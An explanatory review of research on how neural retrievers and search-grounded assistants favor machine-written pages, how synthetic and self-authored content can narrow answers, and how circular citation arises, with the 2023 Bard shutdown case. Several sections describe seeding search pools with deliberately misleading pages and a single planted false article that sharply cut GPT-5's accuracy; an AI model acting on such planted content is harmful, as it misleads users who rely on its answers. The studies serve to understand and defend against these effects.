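Compared with the standard method in the second row, average ranking quality fell about 4%, from 0.493 to 0.475. NDCG@5 didn't change on the main MS MARCO test, but it fell from 0.706 to 0.640 on one of the two smaller tests that use the same passages, and from 0.418 to 0.350 on a collection of arguments.

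The problem isn't limited to retrievers trained on MS MARCO. A version of the Karpukhin team's dense retriever trained only on Google questions and Wikipedia passages favored the rewrites on all 14 datasets, with an average of −0.263. Xion and Nejdl got the opposite result when they trained retrievers on NQ320K, which has the same kinds of questions and passages. But their training passages came from the collection they later searched, so the retrievers had already been trained on some of the human versions and none of the rewrites. The difficult BM25 passages in the Karpukhin team's training data could also have created a style gap.

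### Removing the direction from the vectors

The other remedy works on finished retrievers. It estimates the average direction from human to machine-written text and removes that component from every passage vector:

$$v'=v-\langle v,n\rangle\,n$$

Here *v* is the passage's vector, *n* is the direction scaled to length 1, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. In a two-dimensional example where the second number represents style, a rewrite has the vector (0.6, 0.5), its original has (0.6, 0.3), and the question has (1, 0.5). The rewrite scores 0.85 and the original scores 0.75. Removing the style component turns both passages into (0.6, 0), so both score 0.60.

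To test this on passages the method had not seen, the team estimated the direction for each dataset from samples of the others. Average ΔNDSR@5 over all 14 datasets shrank for all five supervised retrievers, with DRAGON keeping 68% of its original preference and ANCE 13%. The correction overshot on some datasets and reversed ANCE's preference, which lowered its average. Ignoring the sign, ANCE kept about 39%. In a direct comparison on five datasets, this method left 51% of the preference on average, and the perplexity correction by Wang and colleagues left 65%.

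Ranking quality appears to fall only slightly. In an earlier version of the experiment, which estimated the direction from each dataset's own passages, average NDCG@5 fell by no more than 0.003 for any retriever, but that version also removed less of the preference.

The team repeated the test with rewrites by Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model. Before the correction, all five supervised retrievers favored these rewrites on all five datasets, so the preference is not limited to Llama 2's rewrites. The correction reduced the preference in 23 of the 25 retriever-dataset pairs.

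### Retrievers in commercial assistants

Neither paper tested the retrievers behind ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Applying the training-data explanation to them would require knowing which passages their developers treated as relevant, where the non-relevant examples came from, and how much of the training text was machine-written. For example, a company that trains on clicks instead of editors' labels could create a different style gap or none. General-purpose models also vary widely, from GTE to BCE, so it is risky to guess a model's preference from its type.

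Perplexity has released a family of embedding models for web-scale retrieval, which it trained contrastively on pairs of questions and documents. This training can produce the preference, depending on the non-relevant examples used. Outsiders could run the paired-rewrite test on these models, though the release alone doesn't show which models the company's assistant uses.

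## What happens when synthetic pages fill a search index

The paired tests compared each human passage with one machine-written passage. On the web, dozens of machine-written pages can compete with the same few human-written ones to answer one question. Yu and colleagues at the South Korean search company NAVER simulated this by adding synthetic pages to small pools of real ones, then counted how many reached the top ten results and how many were cited.

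The researchers use "retrieval collapse" to describe a two-stage process. First, well-made synthetic pages take over the search results and reduce the variety of sources, though the answers still look fine. Then low-quality or deliberately misleading pages enter the results, and the answers get worse. The researchers ran one scenario for each stage.

### Ten real pages and up to twenty synthetic ones

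The team took 1,000 questions with reference answers from MS MARCO and used Google's search API to collect 10 web pages for each. It then added one synthetic page per question in each of 20 rounds. The real pages stayed in the pool, so each question ended up with 10 real pages and 20 synthetic ones.

In each round, a ranker chose the top ten pages, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, used them to write an answer with citations. The team tested two rankers, BM25 and a reranker that also ran on GPT-5-nano. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the answer agreed with the reference.

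The experiment tracks three rates:

- The pool contamination rate is the share of synthetic pages among all the pages available for a question.
- The exposure contamination rate is their share of the top ten.
- The citation contamination rate is their share of the pages that the answer cites.

"Contamination" here refers only to who wrote a page, so an accurate synthetic page counts the same as a false one.

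Suppose the question is how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. In round ten, the pool has ten real pages and ten synthetic ones, so the pool rate is 50%. If BM25 puts seven synthetic pages and three real ones in the top ten, the exposure rate is 70%. An unbiased ranker's exposure rate would equal the pool rate, on average. GPT-5-nano then writes an answer that cites four of the ten pages, three of them synthetic, so the citation rate is 75%. GPT-5-mini checks the answer against the reference, another synthetic page joins the pool, and round eleven begins.

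### Scenario one: well-made summaries

For the first scenario, GPT-5-nano wrote each synthetic page by combining randomly selected real pages for the same question. Yu and colleagues prompted it to act as a specialist in search engine optimization and to work in rare keywords from the real pages. They chose a small, cheap model because content farms would probably do the same.

| Synthetic share of pool | BM25: top ten | BM25: citations | BM25: correct answers | Reranker: top ten | Reranker: citations | Reranker: correct answers |
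|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

The percentages understate how well the summaries did in the early rounds. At a pool rate of 33%, each question had only five summaries, so they could fill at most half of the top ten. On average, BM25 placed 4.3 of the five there, and the reranker placed 4.5. At 50%, each summary was about twice as likely as each real page to make BM25's top ten, and about three times as likely to make the reranker's. At 67%, it was about twice as likely to make either one.

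Answer accuracy barely changed. It stayed between 67.7% and 70.9% even when more than 80% of the citations went to synthetic pages.

### Were the summaries simply better pages?

GPT-5-mini judged 66.8% of the summaries correct, compared with 51.7% of the real pages. It compared each page with the reference answer, so it probably marked a page incorrect if the page covered the topic without answering the question, even if nothing on the page was false.

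Combining pages gives a summary more chances to include the answer. If each real page had an independent 52% chance of containing it, at least one of two pages would contain it 77% of the time. The summaries contained it less often than that, perhaps because pages on the same question tend to either all have the answer or all lack it, or because GPT-5-nano sometimes left it out. The summaries still contained the answer more often than the average real page, so a ranker that favored pages with answers should have ranked them higher.

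By this measure, retrieval improved, so "collapse" is a poor description of the result. If the pages in BM25's top ten were typical of their groups, the share that were correct rose from 52% at the start to about 64% in the last round.

BM25's preference also came partly from the prompt. Huang and colleagues found that BM25 favors the text that best matches the query's words, and the prompt called for rare keywords from pages that Google had already matched to the question.

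The reranker's preference is harder to explain. It could have favored the summaries for their content, for their style (the source bias seen in the paired tests), or because the same model had written them. The experiment can't separate these causes because it lacked a comparison group, such as summaries that people wrote from the same pages.

Zur, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025) take nearly the same step in *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment* and recommend it as a way to improve search. They had models rewrite or summarize Wikipedia passages for 3,610 questions people had typed into Google, then added the results to the collection. When BM25 retrieved five passages per question, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 38.3% to between 46.9% and 49.3%, depending on how it had written the new passages. This is a best case, because the team chose source passages it knew contained the right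 answer. Yu and colleagues chose theirs at random, and accuracy hardly changed in their tests.

Llama 3 did better with no passages (41.9%) than with the original collection (38.3%), so what a model learned in training can matter as much as what it retrieves. The NAVER experiment included no test without retrieval, and MS MARCO's questions are old enough that GPT-5-nano could have learned many of the answers in training. In the first scenario, the share of correct pages in the top ten rose by about 12 points while answer accuracy barely changed. Accuracy on these questions may therefore be a poor measure of whether the retrieved pages got better or worse.

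### What is lost when accuracy holds

Yu and colleagues report a "severe collapse in source diversity", but they inferred it from the share of synthetic pages instead of measuring diversity directly. Eight synthetic pages from unrelated sources could contain more viewpoints than eight human-written pages that repeat the same press release. But in this experiment every summary came from the same ten real pages, so the pool gained almost no new evidence as it grew.

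If each summary drew on three of the ten real pages, each real page would contribute to about six of the twenty summaries. A recipe blog's false claim that cooked rice keeps for two weeks could then appear on up to six more pages, and an assistant that looked for agreement among its sources could find seven pages repeating a claim that came from one. Correct statements spread in the same way, which is why average accuracy can stay steady. But agreement between pages becomes weaker evidence, and a reader who follows a citation reaches a summary instead of the food agency that produced the original information.

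The range of claims that readers see may also narrow. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that every language model system it studied produced less varied claims than a basic web search did, although newer models produced more varied claims than older ones and retrieval increased the variety. Retrieval would presumably help less if most of the retrieved pages summarized the same originals.

### The "Spiral of Silence" simulation

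An earlier simulation shows how a steady average can hide changes in individual answers. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on 200 questions from each of four question sets. The models first answered from memory, and the team added these answers to a collection of human-written text. In each later round, the models answered from what the retriever found in the collection, and the team added those answers too. The title comes from a 1974 theory of public opinion, in which people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their view seem even rarer.

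After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. That figure is less dramatic than it sounds because the five models had by then written about 50 texts per question, enough to fill the whole list. Each text answered exactly that question, whereas few questions have 50 human passages written to answer them.

At first the machine-written answers improved retrieval. With BM25, the share of TriviaQA questions with a correct answer in the top five results rose from 62.5% to 82.0%. Over the following rounds this measure fell by about 20% on average in the two sets the paper examines most closely. The models' own accuracy stayed about the same throughout, while the top five texts became more alike in wording.

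The two trends are compatible because the sources for each question were becoming uniformly right or uniformly wrong. In the early rounds, when a model gave a wrong answer, its top five sources often included one with the right answer. By round ten, they almost never did. When a model answered correctly, nearly all of its top five sources were correct. After the first rounds, few answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The average user was no worse off, but a user who got a wrong answer could now rarely find the right one by checking the sources.

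NAVER's summaries could not produce this pattern because GPT-5-nano wrote all of them from the original pages, not from earlier summaries. The 2024 result depends on models retrieving text that they or other models wrote in previous rounds. Druck and Smith have since simulated this loop with a model retrieving its own answers.

### Scenario two: misleading pages

For the second scenario, the NAVER team started again with the ten real pages and added pages meant to mislead. A model first wrote a clickbait article without seeing the real pages. A second step replaced names and figures in it with plausible but wrong ones.

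| Synthetic share of pool | BM25: top ten | BM25: correct answers | Reranker: top ten | Reranker: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 14.0% | 67.9% | 0.02% | 66.6% |
| 50% | 24.3% | 66.8% | 0.01% | 69.0% |
| 67% | 19.0% | 65.6% | 0.09% | 67.9% |

Even when misleading pages made it into BM25's top ten, GPT-5-nano almost never cited them. Their share of citations peaked at 0.5%.

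BM25 gave misleading pages 19% to 24% of the top-ten places, which Yu and colleagues call a critical vulnerability. But a random order would have given those pages 50% to 67% of the places, so BM25 strongly favored the real pages. In the last round, each real page had an 81% chance of making the top ten, while each misleading page had less than a 10% chance.

Strangely, the number of misleading pages in BM25's top ten fell from 2.4 to 1.9 as the number in the pool doubled. If every page kept its score, adding more misleading pages could not reduce the number that reached the top ten. The scores must have changed, possibly because the new pages altered BM25's word weights.

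The reranker's near-perfect record probably came from responding to something that set the misleading pages apart as a group, such as their clickbait style, which a more careful deceiver could avoid. In round ten, misleading pages took about one in 10,000 top-ten places. The paper credits the reranker with detecting low-quality pages, but the accuracy figures don't fit that explanation. GPT-5-mini judged 48% of the real pages incorrect and 38.4% of the misleading pages correct, since changing some names and figures doesn't always change the answer to the question. A ranker that sorted pages by accuracy would therefore have placed many misleading pages above real ones.

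The evidence that these pages harmed answers is also thin. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points under BM25. Under the reranker, it rose by 2.4 points between the 33% and 50% pools, although GPT-5-nano received nearly the same ten real pages both times. Chance variation between runs is therefore almost as large as the drop under BM25.

### Does the second stage follow from the first?

Yu and colleagues conclude that the dominance of synthetic pages "subsequently facilitates" the corruption of the system. Their experiment didn't test this, because they ran the two scenarios separately. They didn't add misleading pages to a pool already full of summaries and compare the result with adding them to a pool of real pages.

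Such a test might even show the opposite. BM25 ranked the summaries above the real pages and the real pages above the misleading ones, so a pool full of summaries might keep misleading pages out more effectively. The first stage would more plausibly lead to the second if models summarized misleading pages and turned their false claims into well-made articles with the right keywords. In the NAVER experiment, the models had only the real pages to summarize.

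Publishers might also let quality slip as they learn what a ranker rewards. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this over 20 rounds with documents on six subjects, from retail to news. In each round, a Gemini model ranked the documents for each query. The researchers looked at 25 features, such as length and number of statistics, and identified the five that best distinguished the top 10%. A GPT model then rewrote about 29% of the remaining documents to match those five features without changing their facts, and a Claude model rated the quality of the results. Using three model families reduced the chance that a model would favor its own writing.

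Documents closer to the winning profile tended to be slightly better, but this correlation weakened on all six subjects, by 0.07 on average. The largest drop was from 0.20 to 0.10, for general web questions. Rewriting alone doesn't explain the decline, because it was much smaller or disappeared when the researchers tested three of the subjects with randomly chosen features as targets.

This gives only limited support for the second stage. Over 20 rounds, the ranker became a slightly worse guide to quality, but the documents did not clearly get worse. Their average quality hardly changed on several subjects and rose for retail. They barely became more similar, although the H in CHASE stands for homogenization. However, the rewriting model had instructions to preserve the facts, a constraint that a publisher who wants to mislead does not have.

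### Stronger models and live search

GPT-5-nano resisted misleading pages, but even a stronger model may not do so in harder conditions. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles and 587 questions about people, companies and events that don't exist. They removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. The model could run unlimited searches, but in one condition the researchers put a single false article at the top of the first results.

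That one false article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The other five models also did worse, including o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 made about as many searches and page reads as before (an average of 6.6, compared with 6.5), so the conflict between sources didn't lead it to check further. In a small test on one of the worlds, people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

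These conditions are harsher than NAVER's in two ways. Shah and Ozgur put the false article first, while NAVER's misleading pages had to rank against other pages. Their questions also couldn't be answered from memory, whereas memory may have protected GPT-5-nano on the older MS MARCO questions. An assistant is probably most exposed on new or obscure topics, where its training data has little information and the search index has few other pages. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

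Yu and colleagues leave testing on the live web to future work. Existing data from commercial search engines don't show the large advantage that synthetic pages had in Yu and colleagues' first scenario. He and Govindan found that 13.6% of the sites in their Bing results were mostly machine-written, compared with 7.3% in their whole Common Crawl sample. They think the gap is probably because the sample goes back to 2020 and so includes many older sites. The machine-written sites in the Bing results appeared about as often as other sites (6.1 links per site, compared with 6.0). Machine-written material did not rank higher in the Bing results or in Graphite's Google data.

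One reason may be that new content farms have few links from other sites. Another is that conditions unusually favored NAVER's synthetic pages. A model wrote each of them for one specific question, using pages that already ranked well for it, and they competed against only ten others.

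## Assistants that retrieve their own answers

Some web pages repeat an assistant's earlier answers, unlike the synthetic pages in the NAVER experiment, which summarized real ones. A publisher might ask ChatGPT for the best scheduling software and post the result as an article, which ChatGPT could retrieve the next time someone asks. Druck and Smith of Graphite simulated this loop 1,528 times. In 1,216 of the runs (79.6%), the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time, an outcome they call RAG collapse.

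### Turning answers into sources

Each run starts with a question and the real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for it. A model reads the pages and answers the question ten times. Druck and Smith take one or more of these answers, remove the citations, and have the model expand each answer into an online article without changing its content. They add the articles to the sources, the model answers ten more times, and the cycle repeats. They call these articles self-authored because the model wrote them from its own answers.

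They tested three designs:

- **Replace all:** After every round, new articles replace all the sources. A run lasts 10 rounds.
- **Replace one:** After every round, one new article replaces one of the original pages. A run lasts up to 20 rounds.
- **Search pool:** The original pages stay in a pool, which gains one new article per round. A retriever picks the ten most relevant passages from the pool. A run lasts up to 30 rounds.

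The search pool is the most realistic of the three designs, because an article reaches the model's input only if the search ranks it above others in the pool. In the other two, the researchers put the articles into the input directly.

For entity questions (comparisons of named things), a round counts as collapsed if all ten answers name exactly the same things, regardless of order or other wording. Editorial questions (general advice) have no such list to compare, so GPT-5.2 checked ten of the 45 possible pairs of answers. The round counts as collapsed if the answers in all ten pairs were paraphrases of each other. If nine answers agreed and one did not, a sample of ten pairs would miss the odd one out about 8% of the time.

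### An example: the best Twitch streamers

One of the entity questions, about the live-streaming site Twitch, was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" In a replace-one run, GPT-5.2 started with six pages, including Wikipedia's list of the most-followed channels and several rankings from gaming sites. All ten of its first answers mentioned Kai Cenat, five mentioned xQc, and two mentioned Squeezie.

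By round five, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc was in all of them, while Ninja, who was named often in the first round, had disappeared. The list stayed the same for the rest of the run. But when the researchers ran the question nine times, the final list named different streamers each time.

A simplified calculation shows how chance can decide this. Suppose each answer follows the newest article 40% of the time and otherwise keeps to the previous odds. If *p* is the chance that an answer mentions xQc, the chance in the next round is

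$$p'=0.4\,x+0.6\,p$$

where *x* is 1 if the new article mentions xQc and 0 if it doesn't. Starting from 50%, the chance rises to 70% if the answer that becomes an article happens to include xQc, and falls to 30% if it doesn't. From 70%, it moves to 82% or 42%. The average over many runs stays at 50%, but each run drifts toward 0% or 100%, because a model that nearly always mentions xQc will nearly always write articles that do too.

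Names that appeared in most of the first answers, or near the top of them, were more likely to remain, but names that appeared in all ten still dropped out 7% to 10% of the time. In a run on the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* went from all ten answers to none.

### How often and how quickly answers collapsed

These totals, calculated from the published results, combine both types of question and all the models tested:

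| Design | Runs | Collapsed in the first round | Collapsed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all | 158 | 12.7% | 89.2% |
| Replace one | 368 | 7.1% | 87.2% |
| Search pool | 1,002 | 8.0% | 75.2% |

The first round uses only the original pages, so some answers were uniform from the start. In control runs without self-authored articles, the answers varied no more than random sampling would explain and did not collapse.

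In replace-one runs with GPT-5.2 Chat, the version then used in ChatGPT, replacing just one of the five to ten original pages with an article raised the share of entity questions with collapsed answers from 3.0% to 22.8%. Replacing every page raised it only slightly further, to 28.7%.

Models from other companies also collapsed. In replace-one runs on entity questions, the final rate was 80.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 91.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 88.1% for GPT-5.2 Chat on a different set of questions.

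Questions whose first answers named many different things were less likely to collapse, but the correlation (−0.34) explains only about 12% of the variation. Part of the correlation follows from the definition of collapse, since ten lists of 20 names are less likely to be identical than ten lists of five.

To save money, Druck and Smith stopped the larger search-pool runs once the answers had been unanimous for four rounds. This could have inflated the results, because those answers had no chance to diverge again. But the smaller search-pool experiment didn't use this rule, and its collapse rate for entity questions was slightly higher (77.2%, compared with 73.9%). The researchers also avoided several settings that had sped up collapse in their 68 preliminary experiments, such as smaller models, longer passages, and raw answers in place of articles.

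### Machine-written, or written from this answer?

The starting pages suggest that the collapse comes from self-authored articles specifically, not from machine-written text in general. AI had already written 39.7% of the original pages for the replace-one entity questions, yet only 3% of those questions had uniform answers before the first self-authored article appeared.

For a closer test, Druck and Smith looked at round two of these runs, when each question had one self-authored article among its original pages:

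| Type of page | Citation rate |
|---|---|
| Human-written original | 7.4% |
| AI-written original | 9.4% |
| Self-authored article | 38.9% |

The paper doesn't define the citation rate precisely, but it is probably a page's share of all the citations in an answer. Each run used five to ten pages, and one self-authored article at 38.9% plus seven or eight originals at about 8% each would add up to roughly 100%.

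The self-authored articles might simply have been better pages. GPT-5.2 scored every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including accuracy, relevance, organization, and how directly the page answered the question. Druck and Smith then fitted a regression that predicts the citation rate from these scores and the type of page:

$$\text{citation rate}=\beta_0+0.26\,S-0.01\,A+\sum_{k=1}^{8}\gamma_k\,q_k$$

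Here *S* is 1 for a self-authored article, *A* is 1 for an AI-written original, and the *q*'s are the quality scores. With equal scores, a self-authored article has a citation rate 26 percentage points higher than a human-written page. An AI-written original has no significant advantage, with a coefficient of −0.01. The raw gap between self-authored and human-written pages was 31.5 points, so the quality scores account for only five or six points of it.

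An AI-written ranking of streamers on a gaming site and the self-authored article are both machine-written, and an AI-text detector would give them the same label, but only the self-authored article contains the answer that GPT-5.2 gave in round one. AI-written originals had no advantage after the quality controls, so machine writing alone can't explain why the model cited its own articles so often.

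"Self-authored" still means both that the model wrote the prose and that the content is the model's own answer. To separate these, researchers could have Claude write an article from GPT-5.2's answer, or have GPT-5.2 write one from a different answer. Druck and Smith tested neither, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether content or style produces the effect. They suggest similar tests for future work.

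### What else sets the articles apart

Each self-authored article answers the exact question the model receives, which few original pages do. For example, a page about the most-subscribed Twitch channels is relevant to a question about the best streamers, but it answers a slightly different question. The largest quality gap was in directness, where self-authored articles scored 1.23 points higher.

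The regression is meant to remove this advantage, but a five-point scale can't distinguish a page that answers the question well from one written specifically to answer it. Druck and Smith also compared only pages with top scores for directness, organization and relevance. Among these, self-authored articles still had a citation rate of 38.2%, compared with 13.3% for originals. The comparison included 75 of the 101 self-authored articles but only 118 originals, from a pool several times as large.

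Like the NAVER summaries, the article combines information from several pages. If an answer recommends eight streamers, each original page might support three or four of them, while the article supports nearly all. A model looking for a source to cite would then often choose the article, even if it had no preference for its own writing. A person's summary of the same pages would have the same advantage.

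An older experiment, reported in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024), supports this explanation. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a question and two passages with the same correct answer, then asked each model which passage it had used. When one passage was a model's paraphrase of the other, neither model showed much preference for its own version. The researchers then had models write passages directly from the question and its answer. GPT-3.5 chose these passages 86% of the time on one dataset and 75% on the other. Llama 2 chose them 38% and 57% of the time, so the effect may depend on the model. These percentages come from samples of 100 passages.

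Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, found a similar effect when the sources disagreed. They paired a passage retrieved from Wikipedia with a short document a model had written to answer the question, and kept only cases where just one of the two led to the right answer. When the Wikipedia passage was correct, GPT-4 answered correctly only 18% to 19% of the time, although it had answered all of these questions correctly from that passage alone. When the model-written document was correct, GPT-4 was right more than 90% of the time. The test used only these conflicts, and each type of conflict made up less than a tenth of the questions, so the figures don't represent ordinary accuracy.

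Two features of the model-written documents explained part of the preference. They shared more words with the question, and they were complete, whereas the retrieval system had cut the Wikipedia articles into blocks of about 100 words. Tan's team measured the preference on a scale from −1 (always the retrieved passage) to 1 (always the generated document). For Llama 2 13B, it fell from 0.61 to 0.22 when they cut off the generated documents in the same way. Self-authored articles have both features, and Druck and Smith likewise found that shorter passages led to less collapse.

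Another weakness of the quality scores is that GPT-5.2 judged articles written by a closely related model. If it overrated them, the regression would attribute too much of the gap to quality, and the true effect of self-authorship would be larger than 26 points. Random errors in the scores would have the opposite effect, because the 26 points would then include some real differences in quality. Druck and Smith chose a model as judge because a model also decides which pages to cite.

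### Do models favor their own writing?

Druck and Smith interpret the 26 points as a sign of self-bias, citing earlier research on models as judges. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and someone else's. The models tended to choose their own, most strongly when a person had written the alternative. They could also identify their own summaries to some extent, and GPT-4 was correct 73.5% of the time.

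The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. The models' accuracy rose above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose with it. This suggests that recognition contributes to the preference, though the researchers say the correlation doesn't prove it. They use "self" only to mean that the same model produced the text, and don't claim that the model has any concept of itself.

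Later work found that much of the measured preference comes from judges' mistakes on hard questions. A judge that can't tell which answer is right will sometimes choose its own wrong one, which looks like favoritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by comparing the results with those for substitutes of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, the average self-preference fell by almost 99%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference.

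Some experiments find that models prefer AI text in general, not just their own. In *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, scientific papers and films. Żatuchin reanalyzed the data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) to see whether each model favored its own descriptions more than other models' descriptions. For products, a model chose its own description over the human one 78.8% of the time, and another model's description 77.5% of the time. Across all three datasets, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.14). The true difference is unlikely to exceed about 4 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question affects its business.

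All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. Differences between the studies may explain why Druck and Smith found no advantage for AI-written originals. Laurito's team compared two descriptions of the same item, while the original pages in Graphite's simulations differed in content and had already been selected by ChatGPT. Choosing a product is also a different task from citing a source.

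If a model's own prose has an advantage of at most a few points, it can't explain most of the 26. Together with the results for passages written to answer a specific question, this suggests that the articles' content matters more than who wrote them. The evidence is indirect, because the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier and none of the tests measured citations in long answers. If content is the main cause, a human-written article with the same list of streamers could have much the same effect.

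It would also mean that one assistant's answers could influence another's. Żatuchin cites a study by Wu, Zhong and colleagues, who inferred rules for which web content Gemini, GPT and Claude favor. They found that the three shared 79% to 84% of these rules. Gemini might therefore also favor a page based on ChatGPT's answer.

### From the simulation to the live web

Druck and Smith don't claim that collapse is already happening in commercial assistants. Their simulations include no new human-written pages, because adding them would have required many more assumptions. By the last round of a search-pool run, about 30 new articles, all based on one model's answers, compete with the original pages. On the live web, new reviews and news would also appear, and most questions would never have 30 articles copied from one assistant.

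The supply of new human-written pages could shrink, however. *AI and the Collapse of the www*, a theoretical paper, argues that AI answers divert the visits that fund publishers' content. In its model, an AI company that gives too little weight to this effect sends publishers too little traffic to sustain information that is expensive to produce, even when the answers are accurate.

The simulations also use one model at a time, whereas real articles come from many models and many versions of the same model. Druck and Smith ran most questions only once, often at $5 or more each, so the results give little evidence of how likely any particular question is to collapse. They also couldn't tell whether some of the original pages were already based on the model's answers. If so, they argue, the real effect is larger than they measured. They did not test repeatedly adding other kinds of AI-written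 pages, which might also cause collapse.

Search systems may already have defenses that Druck and Smith did not test, such as removing near-duplicate results or instructing the model to give varied answers. Removing near-duplicates helps only if other relevant pages exist, and some pages agree because there is a real consensus.

Axios notes that users want consistent answers when they ask what time a store closes. Even for open questions, some of the lost variety has little value. The first ten answers about Twitch differed because the model's word choice is partly random, not because the answers drew on different sources, and each user sees only one of them. A more serious problem is that the final answer can depend on which early answer became an article. Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject, as it does in its other studies.

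### Several models sharing one pool

*LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different models also become more alike when they share sources. The experiment started with 20 human posts about cryptocurrency, split almost evenly among positive, neutral and negative. Three small models, from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, each read a random half of the posts and wrote one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects. These sentences went into the pool, and the cycle repeated for 60 rounds.

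With three new sentences per round, the synthetic share of the pool after *t* rounds is 3*t* / (20 + 3*t*). It passes 50% after seven rounds and reaches 90% after 60.

At first the models' answers emphasized different things. The Meta model's mentioned interest rates and a price of around $30,000, and the DeepSeek model's mentioned companies such as PayPal and Tesla. By the end, all three sentences mentioned mainstream adoption, institutions, regulation, volatility and security concerns, in nearly the same words. The combined distance between the models' average answers, measured with text vectors, fell from about 20 to about 5.

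The models received their sources at random, so this convergence didn't depend on a retriever favoring machine-written text. But the experiment covers only one question, and its models read half of everything available, while a real assistant reads a few highly ranked pages. The team also proved that a simpler statistical version of the system converges, but the proof assumes that the pool starts empty, which leaves out the human text that might prevent convergence. The team describes convergence as neither good nor bad in itself.

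### Knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024) argues in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* that language models tend to produce the most typical views in their training data and make them easier to find than unusual ones, so people may stop looking for the rest. He calls the resulting long-term narrowing of the information available to people "knowledge collapse". The Decoder gives his example of someone who asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy", which isn't a hallucination but leaves out other explanations.

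Uniform answers from one assistant don't necessarily cause knowledge collapse, since people can still read other sources. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) similarly argues that uniform output becomes a problem when a few AI systems supply much of what people read. Axios describes a Wharton study in which people who used ChatGPT for research had stronger ideas individually, but their ideas became more alike.

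Economists use the same term for a different process. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), people who learn something for their own purposes also add to what society knows. AI advice gives them less reason to learn, and under some conditions the shared stock of useful knowledge gradually disappears. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that this result depends on how much less effort people put into learning, which the economists did not measure, and on the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge.

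Druck and Smith connect Peterson's idea to their own results with the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time, then writes an article about them without further help. A detector would correctly classify the article as human-written, but its list of films came from ChatGPT. An assistant that retrieves the article could treat it as independent support for that list.

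## Documented cases of circular citation

Circular citation is older than AI assistants. In its best-known form, someone adds an unsourced claim to Wikipedia, a newspaper repeats it, and an editor then cites the newspaper as the claim's source. The claim now seems to be supported by both an encyclopedia and a newspaper, although nobody has checked it. In 2011 the webcomic *xkcd* named this process "citogenesis".

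Such errors can last for years. In 2009 someone wrote in the Wikipedia article on the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, that it was released in 1991, and the BBC repeated the error in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed that the watch came out in 1989, but the BBC's reputation made the wrong year hard to remove. Wikipedia editors restored the correct year only after a 2019 news report about the error.

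A search-grounded assistant's citation is circular if a claim seems to have independent support but its sources derive from one another or from an assistant's own output. Documenting a case requires showing where the claim started, that later pages got it from that source, and that an assistant treated those pages as separate support.

Two pages can agree because both are right, so agreement alone doesn't prove copying. Shared mistakes are better evidence, because two writers are unlikely to invent the same false detail independently. It is hardest to show how an assistant used the pages, because outsiders can't see how it weighs them. They usually see only several links next to one claim.

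A copied report adds no new evidence. Suppose a blog is four times as likely to report a Google update that happened as one that didn't. Starting from even odds, one blog's report makes the update 80% likely, and a second, independent blog's report raises that to 94%. If the second blog copied the first, the probability should stay at 80%.

### Bard's supposed shutdown in 2023

An early case occurred in March 2023, when Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public. A user, Juan Buis, asked how long it would take Google to shut Bard down. Bard answered that Google had already done so on March 21 because too few people used it. According to Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* (2023), the source was a joke on the forum Hacker News that Google would close Bard in a year.

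Buis posted the answer on Twitter, and Windows Central reported that the answer was wrong. By the morning of March 22, Microsoft's Bing Chat was also telling users that Bard had shut down, and it cited the Windows Central article as evidence.

Most of this chain is documented, but where Bard got its details is less clear. The Verge's *Google and Microsoft's chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) mentions that someone had also used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of a shutdown. That text could have supplied the date and the reason, which don't appear in Windows Central's description of the joke.

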